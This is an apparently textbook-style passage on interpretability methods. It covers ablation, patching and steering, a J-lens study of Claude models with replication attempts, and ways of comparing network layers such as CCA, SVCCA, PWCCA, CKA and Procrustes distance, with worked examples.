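Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature while the network runs and observing the output. There are three common ways to do this.

Ablation removes a feature with unit direction v by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where h·v is the total from the reading procedure above. If the output gets worse, the network was relying on what was removed. If the output doesn't change, the network may not use the feature, or another part may have compensated for its removal.

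Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of China is", then copies one layer's activation at the country's name from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Beijing, that activation carries enough information about the country to determine the answer. The test doesn't show which part of the activation matters, unless the researcher patches only one direction.

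Steering replaces h with h + αv, adding a multiple of a direction v. If the output changes, the direction can influence the model, but the model may not normally use it that way.

All three can mislead by producing activations that the network never produces itself. In the two-neuron layer, suppose code is active, so h is (−0.5, 0.866), and a researcher steers towards French. With α = 1, the result is (0.5, 0.866), the normal activation for French text with code. With α = 2, it is (1.5, 0.866), and the reading for code falls to zero, although the researcher meant only to add French. Ablating the French direction can also change the reading for code. It turns (0.5, 0.866) into (0, 0.866), which raises that reading from 0.5 to 0.75.

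In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, the Anthropic team held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature is related to the bridge, but it shows little about what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Patching stays closer to the normal range because each activation comes from a real input, although the patched activation and the rest of the network's state may never occur together on any real input. A useful control is a change of the same size in a random direction. If the random change disrupts the output as much, the original effect was not specific to the feature.

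### Reading a layer by its effect on later words

The most extensive recent use of these tests on a language model's layers comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the fact that a small change to a layer's activation changes the final layer in roughly direct proportion. The table of these proportions is called the Jacobian. They computed it for many positions in 1,000 texts, including the effect of each position on later ones, and took the average, J. To read an activation h, they skip all the remaining layers and use J in their place:

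scores = softmax(norm(hJ)U).

Here norm is the model's usual normalisation, and U is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token (a word or part of a word). The highest-scoring tokens show what the activation tends to make the model output. An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to the middle layers, in effect assuming that J changes nothing.

Each token thus has its own direction in each layer. Unlike an SAE's features, these directions are already labelled, each by its token, but concepts without a single-token name are hard to find this way. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so most of what a layer represents lies outside it.

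### Where the structure appears

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered the layers from 0 to 100 regardless of model size. Before about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they correspond to abstract concepts that often persist from one word to the next, and in the last few layers they correspond mostly to the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readings around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, appeared at the end.

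The early layers may look empty only because an average Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. A test that didn't use the J-lens gives some evidence that the boundary at layer 38 is real. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation shifted gradually with the blend, while from about layer 38 it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. However, this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

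### What the interventions show

For the main causal test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two concepts inside the model. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. They measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

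The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8". The animal swap would then change the answer without changing any reasoning, and it should work at the same depth as swapping the answers. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each unspoken concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held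 the J-space part fixed.

The tests also distinguish information that is present from information that a task uses. When the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model identified the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish.

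Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero, while classifying sentiment and finding answers in a text were hardly affected. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, through which the brain would make a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The causal results don't depend on that comparison, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

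### Attempts to repeat the results

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses that Anthropic invited before publication. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and co-authored both negative SAE studies. He accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared space. He and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. Swaps changed the model's reports in the expected direction, though weakly. The middle layers looked more like two or three overlapping bands than one block. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

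On questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the experiment could not rule out that the two directions overlap. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. He also warns that errors in the J-lens matter more for interventions than for reading, because an ablation removes only part of a concept and a stronger push amplifies the errors along with the concept. Swaps often failed in Claude as well. Gurnee and colleagues tried them on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

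The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that replication failed on this much older and smaller model. The evidence for a distinct middle band is therefore strongest in Anthropic's large models, and the band's boundaries may well differ in other models. Nanda expects the J-lens to be about as useful as SAEs, good for suggesting what a model might be doing but less good for confirming it.

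## Canonical correlation as a way to align two layers

The methods so far interpret one layer of one network. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can compare two layers whose neurons don't correspond one to one, because it compares weighted sums of neurons rather than single neurons. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes how Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936 to relate two sets of measurements on the same subjects, such as schoolchildren's scores in reading and arithmetic. For neural networks, the subjects are the inputs used for the comparison, and the measurements are each layer's activations.

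### Definition

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers on the same n inputs, with each column's average subtracted. The layers may have different numbers of neurons. A list of weights w, one for each neuron in the first layer, turns X into a single column Xw with one number per input. A list s does the same for Y. CCA looks for the w and s that make these two columns correlate as strongly as possible:

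ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Ys).

The value ρ₁ is the first canonical correlation, and w and s are the first pair of canonical directions. The search then repeats, but the new Xw must be uncorrelated with every earlier Xw, and the new Ys with every earlier Ys. Without this restriction, the search would return the same pair. It ends when the smaller layer has no directions left, so layers with 50 and 200 neurons have 50 canonical correlations. None of them is negative, since reversing the sign of s would make a negative correlation positive.

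### Solving it by whitening

Because the columns have mean zero, the correlation is

corr(Xw, Ys) = wᵀXᵀYs / (√(wᵀXᵀXw) · √(sᵀYᵀYs)).

The denominator makes this awkward to maximise. Whitening simplifies it by rescaling each layer so that its neurons are uncorrelated and all have the same spread. In terms of the weights, this means substituting w = (XᵀX)^(−1/2)u and s = (YᵀY)^(−1/2)v. Then wᵀXᵀXw is just uᵀu, and likewise for s, so the correlation becomes

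uᵀMv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where M = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2).

M, the whitened cross-covariance, contains the correlation of every whitened neuron in one layer with every whitened neuron in the other. The correlation we want to maximise depends only on the directions of u and v, so we can give both length 1 and maximise uᵀMv.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) does exactly this. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each made of a left direction uᵢ, a right direction vᵢ and a non-negative number dᵢ, the singular value. The left directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the right ones. For M this gives

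uᵀMv = d₁(u·u₁)(v·v₁) + d₂(u·u₂)(v·v₂) + …

With the singular values in decreasing order, the sum can't exceed d₁, and it reaches d₁ when u = u₁ and v = v₁. The first canonical correlation is therefore the largest singular value of M. The dot product of Xw₁ and Xw₂ equals u₁·u₂, so two weighted sums are uncorrelated exactly when their whitened directions are at right angles. The singular vectors therefore meet the restriction on later pairs, and the second singular value is the second canonical correlation, and so on. Healy introduced this solution in 1957, according to *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017).

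The inverse square roots exist only if no neuron is an exact linear combination of the others on the chosen inputs. This requires more inputs than neurons, and even then, having too few inputs inflates the correlations.

### The running example

The two columns of X each have squared length 2 and are uncorrelated, so XᵀX is 2 times the identity matrix. Y is XQ, where Q is the 45-degree rotation with rows (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). YᵀY is also 2 times the identity, and XᵀY is 2Q. Whitening divides by √2 on each side, which leaves M = Q. The singular values of a rotation are all 1, so both canonical correlations are 1, even though no neuron in Y has a correlation above 0.707 with any neuron in X.

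Z is X with its first column multiplied by 10, so XᵀZ has 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Whitening X divides both diagonal entries by √2, and whitening Z divides the first by √200 and the second by √2. The results are 20/20 and 2/2, so the canonical correlations are again 1 and 1.

Applying any invertible linear map A to a layer's neurons leaves the best correlations found by CCA unchanged. Every weighted sum Xw of the original neurons is also a weighted sum of the transformed ones, since Xw = (XA)(A⁻¹w), so CCA searches the same set of weighted sums.

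A layer that differs from X by more than a linear map gives a different result. One example is R, the two-neuron ReLU layer that made dogs linearly separable from cats, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0). After centring, linear combinations of its neurons give (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the two dogs from each other, and (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates dogs from cats. The first is also a neuron of X. The second is uncorrelated with both neurons of X, so the canonical correlations of X and R are 1 and 0. The zero is consistent with the failure of every linear probe on X to separate dogs from cats, because CCA also detects only linear relationships.

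### Correlations as angles

CCA also has a geometric meaning, which Karakasis and Saad trace to Hotelling's original paper. A neuron's activations on n inputs are a point in n-dimensional space. The weighted sums of a layer's neurons form a subspace through the origin, such as a line for one neuron or a plane for two neurons that are not multiples of each other. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two layers' subspaces. The first angle is the smallest between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between lines perpendicular to those already chosen.

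X, Y and Z span the same plane, so both angles between any two of them are 0 degrees and both cosines are 1. R's plane shares one line with that plane and is otherwise perpendicular to it, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. An invertible linear map changes the neurons inside a layer's subspace but not the subspace itself.

A correlation of 1 means that each layer can reproduce the same column exactly on the chosen inputs, but the two networks don't necessarily share a meaningful property. Karakasis and Saad warn that the transformations themselves can create the agreement, especially when the method allows a large class of them.

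### SVCCA

Plain CCA gives every direction in a layer the same importance, including directions along which the activations barely vary. Raghu and colleagues dealt with this by removing the small directions first. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), has four steps:

1. Record the centred activation matrices of both layers on the same inputs.
2. Apply the SVD to each matrix separately, and keep the fewest directions that together explain 99 per cent of its variance.
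3. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

The average is

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c,

where c is the number of directions in the smaller of the reduced matrices.

CCA alone is not enough to compare two layers because it does not distinguish useful dimensions from noise. In one example, layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C have 200 each. In both B and C, 50 dimensions match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B, but in C they are useful directions that A lacks. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 in both comparisons, although A captures everything useful in B and only a quarter of the useful dimensions in C.

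If the noise is small enough, the SVD step cuts B to about 50 directions and leaves C with 200. The number of directions kept distinguishes the two cases, but the average does not. A has only 50 directions, so c is 50 and the average is 1 in both comparisons. A researcher therefore has to report the number of directions kept as well as the score. The SVD step does change the average when both layers contain noise. Given plenty of inputs, two layers like B, each with its own noise, would have an average of about 0.25 without the SVD step and 1 once it removes the noise.

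The 99 per cent rule can make SVCCA miss a linear relationship between two representations. The first column of Z accounts for 200/202 of the variance, or 99.01 per cent, so SVCCA discards the second. Let Z′ be X with its second column multiplied by 10 instead. SVCCA keeps only that column, which is uncorrelated with the one it keeps from Z, so the score for Z and Z′ is 0. Plain CCA gives two correlations of 1. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map doesn't change which subspace the method keeps, and this example is an extreme case.

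The SVCCA score also depends on the exact rule for choosing which directions to keep. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to 99 per cent of the variance, which is the sum of the squared singular values, but the appendix uses the sum of the singular values themselves. Under the appendix's rule, the first column of Z accounts for only 91 per cent of the total, so SVCCA keeps both columns, and Z and Z′ score 1. Results from two implementations may therefore not be comparable. A direction with low variance also isn't necessarily noise, since a feature that is active on very few inputs has low variance too.

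### How few directions a layer needs

Raghu and colleagues tested whether the directions that SVCCA ranks highest matter to the network. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and applied SVCCA to the same layer in both. Then they projected the layer's output onto the top k directions and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it. For a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. The network needed far more than 25 neurons to reach that accuracy when they were chosen at random or by highest activation.

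They also checked whether the directions were just a few important neurons. In one layer, the network did worse when they kept the 100 neurons that contributed most to the top directions than when they kept the first 20 directions. Those directions must therefore be spread over at least five neurons each, on average.

Because this is an intervention, it supports a stronger claim than a correlation would, that a small subspace is enough for the network to do its task. It is weaker evidence for CCA in particular, because both baselines consist of single neurons, and the largest directions from the SVD alone might have done about as well as the ones that also matched a second network. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so a layer near the output may need few directions anyway.

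### A shortcut for convolutional layers

CCA is slow for wide layers because the time taken by standard eigenvalue methods grows with the cube of the number of neurons. This is a serious obstacle for convolutional layers if each combination of channel and position counts as a neuron. In the earlier example of 96 channels at 55 × 55 positions, the covariance matrix has about 84 billion entries.

Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a channel's activations over all positions as the strengths of wave patterns of different frequencies. The transform acts as a rotation, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite one, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance and direction between them. Different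 frequencies are then uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix splits into one small block per frequency, which holds the covariances between channels. In the example, that means 3,025 blocks of 96 × 96, or about 28 million entries.

The proof also requires all earlier layers to be convolutional or pooling layers that wrap around at the image edges in the same way. Real datasets don't contain every shifted image, so the method is an approximation for them. For one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, Raghu and colleagues found that the transformed covariance was close to diagonal without the shifted copies and became exactly diagonal when they were included.

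They used the shortcut to compare layers of an ImageNet network with its output scores for five classes. Correlations with the scores for similar dog breeds followed similar curves across the layers, while the correlation with the fire truck score rose in earlier layers. When Y is a single output score, CCA amounts to a linear probe fitted by regression, so this experiment is as much an example of probing as of comparing layers.

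### Weighting the directions

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed weighting the correlations instead of discarding directions. They noticed that many canonical directions kept changing after a network's accuracy had settled, which suggests that its accuracy doesn't depend on them. A plain average gives these directions the same weight as the stable ones.

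Their method, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Let hᵢ be the column Xwᵢ scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the column of neuron j. The raw weight of direction i is the sum of the absolute dot products of hᵢ with all the neurons:

aᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + … + |hᵢ·x_p|.

The similarity is the weighted average of the correlations,

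PWCCA = (a₁ρ₁ + a₂ρ₂ + … + a_cρ_c) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_c),

and the corresponding distance is 1 minus this value.

For example, Z and R have canonical correlations of 1 and 0, as X and R do. They share the direction of Z's first neuron, which has a raw weight of 14.14, compared with 1.41 for the second. PWCCA is therefore 14.14/15.56 = 0.91, while the plain average is 0.5.

The weights come only from the first layer, so the order of the layers matters. With the weights from R, the shared direction has a raw weight of 1.41 and the other has 1, and the score falls to 0.59. Both values are correct, but the one with weights from Z measures how much of Z has a counterpart in R, while 0.59 measures how much of R has a counterpart in Z. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry in a footnote, and Kornblith and colleagues add the scores for the two orders when they need a symmetric measure.

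In the table below, SVCCA uses the 99 per cent of variance rule and PWCCA takes its weights from the layer named first.

| Layers | Canonical correlations | Plain average | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Z | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z and Z′ | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X and R | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z and R | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers whose shared part they knew. Each layer had 200 neurons, with values for 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the dimensions carried a signal common to both layers. They rotated this signal in the second layer and filled the remaining dimensions with smaller, independent noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain average increasingly underestimated what the layers had in common. PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA performed better than the plain average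 but worse than PWCCA.

The test's design favours PWCCA because the signal was larger than the noise, a condition PWCCA's weighting depends on. Morcos and colleagues defend this set-up by pointing out that networks usually still work after their small weights are removed. If a network relied on a direction with little activity, PWCCA would give that direction little weight, as it does noise.

PWCCA also loses some of CCA's invariance. Kornblith and colleagues list it as invariant to uniform scaling but not to rotations, because a sum of absolute values depends on the neuron axes. They show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns the formula into the share of the first layer's variance that a linear regression on the second layer explains. They object more generally to measures that ignore the scale of directions, and in their tests plain CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA all did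 poorly at matching corresponding layers of convolutional networks.

### What the directions add to a score

An average correlation of 0.5 can mean that half the directions match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that all of them match moderately well. The individual correlations distinguish these cases, and the directions show what matches. For X and R, the inputs at the two extremes of the shared direction are the two dogs, so both layers separate the dogs along this direction. Google's code for both methods, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), returns the directions along with the correlations.

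When several canonical correlations are equal, as with X and Y, we can rotate the matching directions together in both layers without changing any correlation. CCA then identifies the shared subspace but no particular axes within it, so a label for one of those axes would be arbitrary.

The directions can also be used to experiment on the network itself, as in the projection onto 25 directions, which leads to a way of compressing networks. Suppose the next layer computes xW from the activations x, and the columns of P are k orthonormal directions that span the subspace to keep. Replacing xW with (xP)(PᵀW) reduces the activations to k numbers, which takes fewer weights and less computation when k is small. Raghu and colleagues used this method to reduce each of the last five layers of a CIFAR-10 network to 0.35 of its original size with hardly any loss of accuracy. They got better results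 when they chose the directions by comparing each layer with the network's outputs rather than with a second network.

Merging two networks is a demanding test of an alignment between their layers. In *Harmony in Diversity*, Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues (2024) collected the canonical directions of one network's layer in a matrix P₁ and those of the other's in P₂. Multiplying the second network's activations at that layer by P₂P₁⁻¹ maps them into the space the two layers share and then to the first network's neurons. They applied this map to the second network's weights, applied its inverse at the input to the next layer, and averaged the two networks' weights. The inverse doesn't exactly undo the map after a ReLU, so the transformed network no longer computes quite the same function.

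Even so, it worked well for VGG11, a standard image classifier. Two separately trained copies averaged 87.27 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the merged network scored 82.65 per cent. The next best method scored 55.40 per cent, and averaging without alignment scored 10.54 per cent, about the level of guessing. The method also helped when Horoi and colleagues trained the two networks on different data. One network received most of the examples from half the classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and the other received the remaining examples. The merged network scored 66.35 per cent, slightly above the separate networks' average of 65.66.

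The success of merging depended heavily on the networks' architecture and width. The networks in the CIFAR-100 experiment were eight times wider than usual. At the usual width, with all the training data, two networks of the same design averaged 69.21 per cent accuracy, but merging them with CCA gave only 31.79 per cent.

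## Comparing layers by the distances between inputs

CCA compares two layers by finding directions in one that match directions in the other. We can instead measure the distance between every pair of inputs in each layer, then check whether pairs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. This doesn't require matching directions or neurons, and the layers can have different widths.

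### Correlating distances

Paul Churchland argued that similar concepts lie close together in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell whether two networks had the same space, since the dimensions might mean different things. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied with an early version of this approach in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. They argued that two networks have the same space if the distances between points are the same in both, even if the dimensions don't match.

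One way to compare two layers on the same m inputs is to calculate the m(m − 1)/2 distances between the rows of each layer's activation matrix, where each row holds the activations for one input, and then correlate the two lists of distances. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a layer's activations doesn't change the distances, and uniform scaling doesn't change the correlation.

They tried this on small networks with three hidden neurons that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories. The samples came in four numerical encodings, with five networks trained on each. Correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were above 0.87, and correlations between networks trained on different encodings were above 0.8 for three of the four encodings. Two of those three had almost the same distances at the input, so their agreement is unsurprising. The third, a binary encoding, is more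 informative because its input distances had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of the other two. But all the networks learned the same five labels, so part of the agreement probably comes from each one grouping samples of the same colour.

Neuroscientists had a similar problem, since the units of a computer model don't correspond to the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a method (RSA) that avoids it. The researcher makes a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of stimuli, once for the brain region and once for the model, and compares the tables. Each table shows which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Researchers traditionally compare the tables with a rank correlation,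 which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities.

In X, from the running example, two pairs of inputs are 2 apart and the other four pairs are 1.414 apart. Y has the same distances, so the correlation between the distances in X and Y is 1. In Z, the two pairs that were 2 apart in X are 20 and 2 apart, and the other four are 10.05 apart. The correlation between the distances in X and Z is only 0.09, and the rank correlation is 0, although Z differs from X only in the scale of one neuron.

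### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. X has one row for each input, and entry (i, j) of the matrix XXᵀ is the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ of rows i and j. These dot products determine the distances, because the squared distance between rows i and j is xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ.

To compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ, we multiply them entry by entry and add the results. This inner product has a second form:

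⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖².

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first step holds because both matrices are symmetric. The second moves the last factor to the front, which never changes a trace. The third holds because YᵀXXᵀY is YᵀX multiplied by its own transpose. With centred columns, the left side, which compares inputs with inputs, equals the right side, which compares every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other.

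That number grows with the size of the activations, so Kornblith and colleagues divide it by its value for each layer compared with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when we treat each matrix as one long list of numbers. Statisticians in the 1970s called this quantity the RV coefficient.

For X and Y, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are identical, so CKA is 1. For X and Z, ZᵀX has 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared Frobenius norm is 400 + 4 = 404. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, so its norm is √8 = 2.83, and ZᵀZ has 200 and 2, so its norm is 200.01. CKA is therefore 404 / (2.83 × 200.01) = 0.714.

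Multiplying the first column of X by 1,000 instead of 10 would lower the score only from 0.714 to 0.707, so a score of 0.714 is not by itself a sign of strong agreement. The distance correlation for the same two layers was 0.09. Different measures do not share a common scale, and a single score means little without something to compare it with.

Another measure of similarity between inputs, known as a kernel, can replace the dot product. A common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance and found that the RBF kernel usually gave results similar to linear CKA.

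### What a measure should ignore

CCA treats X and Z as identical, whereas CKA distinguishes them. Kornblith and colleagues give one practical argument for distinguishing them and another based on how networks learn.

The practical argument is a theorem about measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map. Let X and Y be two layers' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Suppose both layers have p neurons, p is at least the number of inputs, and each matrix has linearly independent rows. Then any such measure gives X and Y the same score against any third layer. To prove this, add rows to X until it becomes a square invertible matrix X⁺, and do the same for Y. Let A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺. Then X⁺A = Y⁺, and the original rows give XA = Y. Since A is invertible, replacing X with Y leaves the score unchanged. In particular, Y scores as high against X as X does against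 itself.

This is an obstacle for convolutional networks. A researcher would need more than 290,400 images for a meaningful CCA of the 290,400-column layer in the networks of Li and colleagues. Some layers have more neurons than there are images in the training set, and Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a comparison to need more data than training did. Measures that are invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling remain usable, although the usual estimate of CKA is biased when there are few inputs.

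The other argument is that scale is informative. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns and how soon. Rotating the inputs does not do this in a linear network. Kornblith and colleagues also show that networks with different random starts develop similar large principal components, and hence similar distances between inputs. Methods that transfer the style of one picture to another depend on these distances. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their largest components as to a pair that match only in their smallest.

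Raghu and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a measure that ignores invertible linear maps, because the next layer can undo them. A trained network can therefore use a faint direction as easily as a strong one by giving the faint one larger weights. The argument about gradient descent does not refute this, because it concerns what a network is likely to learn rather than what it can use once trained.

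CKA can also stay high when a layer loses a low-variance direction. Suppose we replace the second neuron of Z with one that outputs 0.5 for inputs 1 and 2 and −0.5 for inputs 3 and 4. Inputs 3 and 4 then have identical representations, yet the new layer's CKA with Z is 0.9999. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so one of the two directions has no counterpart. X contains all the information in Z, but its CKA with Z is far lower than the new layer's.

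One could go further and ignore every change that preserves information, including nonlinear ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar when neither contains any information about the input that the other lacks. By this definition X, Y and Z are all equivalent, as is any other layer that gives the four inputs four different rows. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information, a related measure, because it would be the same for any two layers of a network whose every layer is invertible. A strict test of information can't distinguish the layers of such a network, although a researcher may want to study how they differ in making that information accessible.

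Neither side's measure ignores exactly the changes that a real layer can undergo without altering the network's output. For example, CKA ignores rotations that a ReLU layer could not produce, but treats rescalings of individual neurons, which it could produce, as differences. The network's symmetries therefore can't settle which measure to use, and the choice has to depend on the purpose of the comparison.

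### CKA as weighted CCA

The two measures are closer than the dispute suggests. Let uᵢ be the principal components of the first layer, written as columns of length 1 with one number per input, and let λᵢ be the sum of squares along each, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second layer. With p₁ as the number of neurons in the narrower layer, the average squared canonical correlation is

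(1/p₁) Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)²,

and linear CKA is

Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

Both add up the squared overlaps between components, but CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components. The variances are proportional to 2 and 2 for X, and to 200 and 2 for Z. The components of X and Z coincide, so the sum is 2 × 200 + 2 × 2 = 404, as before.

CKA needs no cut-off, unlike SVCCA, and takes its weights from both layers, whereas PWCCA takes them from only one. Different neurons have the large scale in Z and Z′, and the CKA between them is 800/40,004 = 0.02, while plain CCA gives 1.

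### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for such measures, using two networks of the same design trained from different random starts. For each layer in the first network, a good measure should usually give the highest similarity score to the layer in the same position in the second.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compares ten networks with ten layers each, trained on CIFAR-10. It leaves out the output layer, so a random guess at the matching layer would be right about 11 per cent of the time. It also compares the 12 encoder sublayers of ten transformers trained to translate English into German, where a random guess would be right about 8 per cent of the time. The table gives a range for the transformers because activations were recorded at four locations in each sublayer.

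| Measure | Convolutional networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
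| CKA with an RBF kernel (σ = 0.4 × median distance) | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

On the convolutional networks, the CCA-based methods did little or no better than guessing. Other cut-offs for SVCCA didn't help. CKA was almost always right, and its normalisation was essential, since the same quantity without the division scored only 22.2 per cent.

On transformers, by contrast, every measure did far better than chance, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four locations. These layers all have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens, so having too few inputs should be much less of a problem. CKA's large lead on convolutional networks is therefore probably due in large part to the number of neurons per image, which makes it weaker evidence that scale is meaningful.

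Another result from the transformers supports the claim about scale more directly. Each sublayer includes a step that multiplies every neuron by its own learned factor. CCA gives identical scores before and after this step, but linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent after it. The CKA scores after this step, unlike those from the other measures, also showed that sublayers that move information between words resembled one another, as did sublayers that process each word separately. The learned factors therefore contained structure that was consistent across training runs.

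The test assumes that layers in the same position perform the same function, which is plausible for networks with identical designs but not guaranteed. It also checks only whether a measure ranks the right layer first, not whether its score reflects how much two layers have in common.

### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Procrustes distance is a more literal way to compare two clouds of points. We rotate or reflect one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measure what separates them:

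d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all orthogonal matrices Q.

The best Q comes from the singular value decomposition of YᵀX, and the squared distance is

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …),

where the sᵢ are the singular values of YᵀX. CKA depends on the same singular values but squares them, so it puts more weight on the largest. The distance from X to Y is 0. For X and Z, ‖X‖² is 4, ‖Z‖² is 202 and the singular values are 20 and 2, so d² = 206 − 44 = 162 and d = 12.7.

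This distance changes if we scale either layer. We can remove this effect by dividing each matrix by its norm and measuring the angle between the two after the best rotation. The cosine of this angle is (s₁ + s₂ + …)/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖). For X and Z, it is 22/28.4 = 0.774, so the angle is 39.3 degrees.

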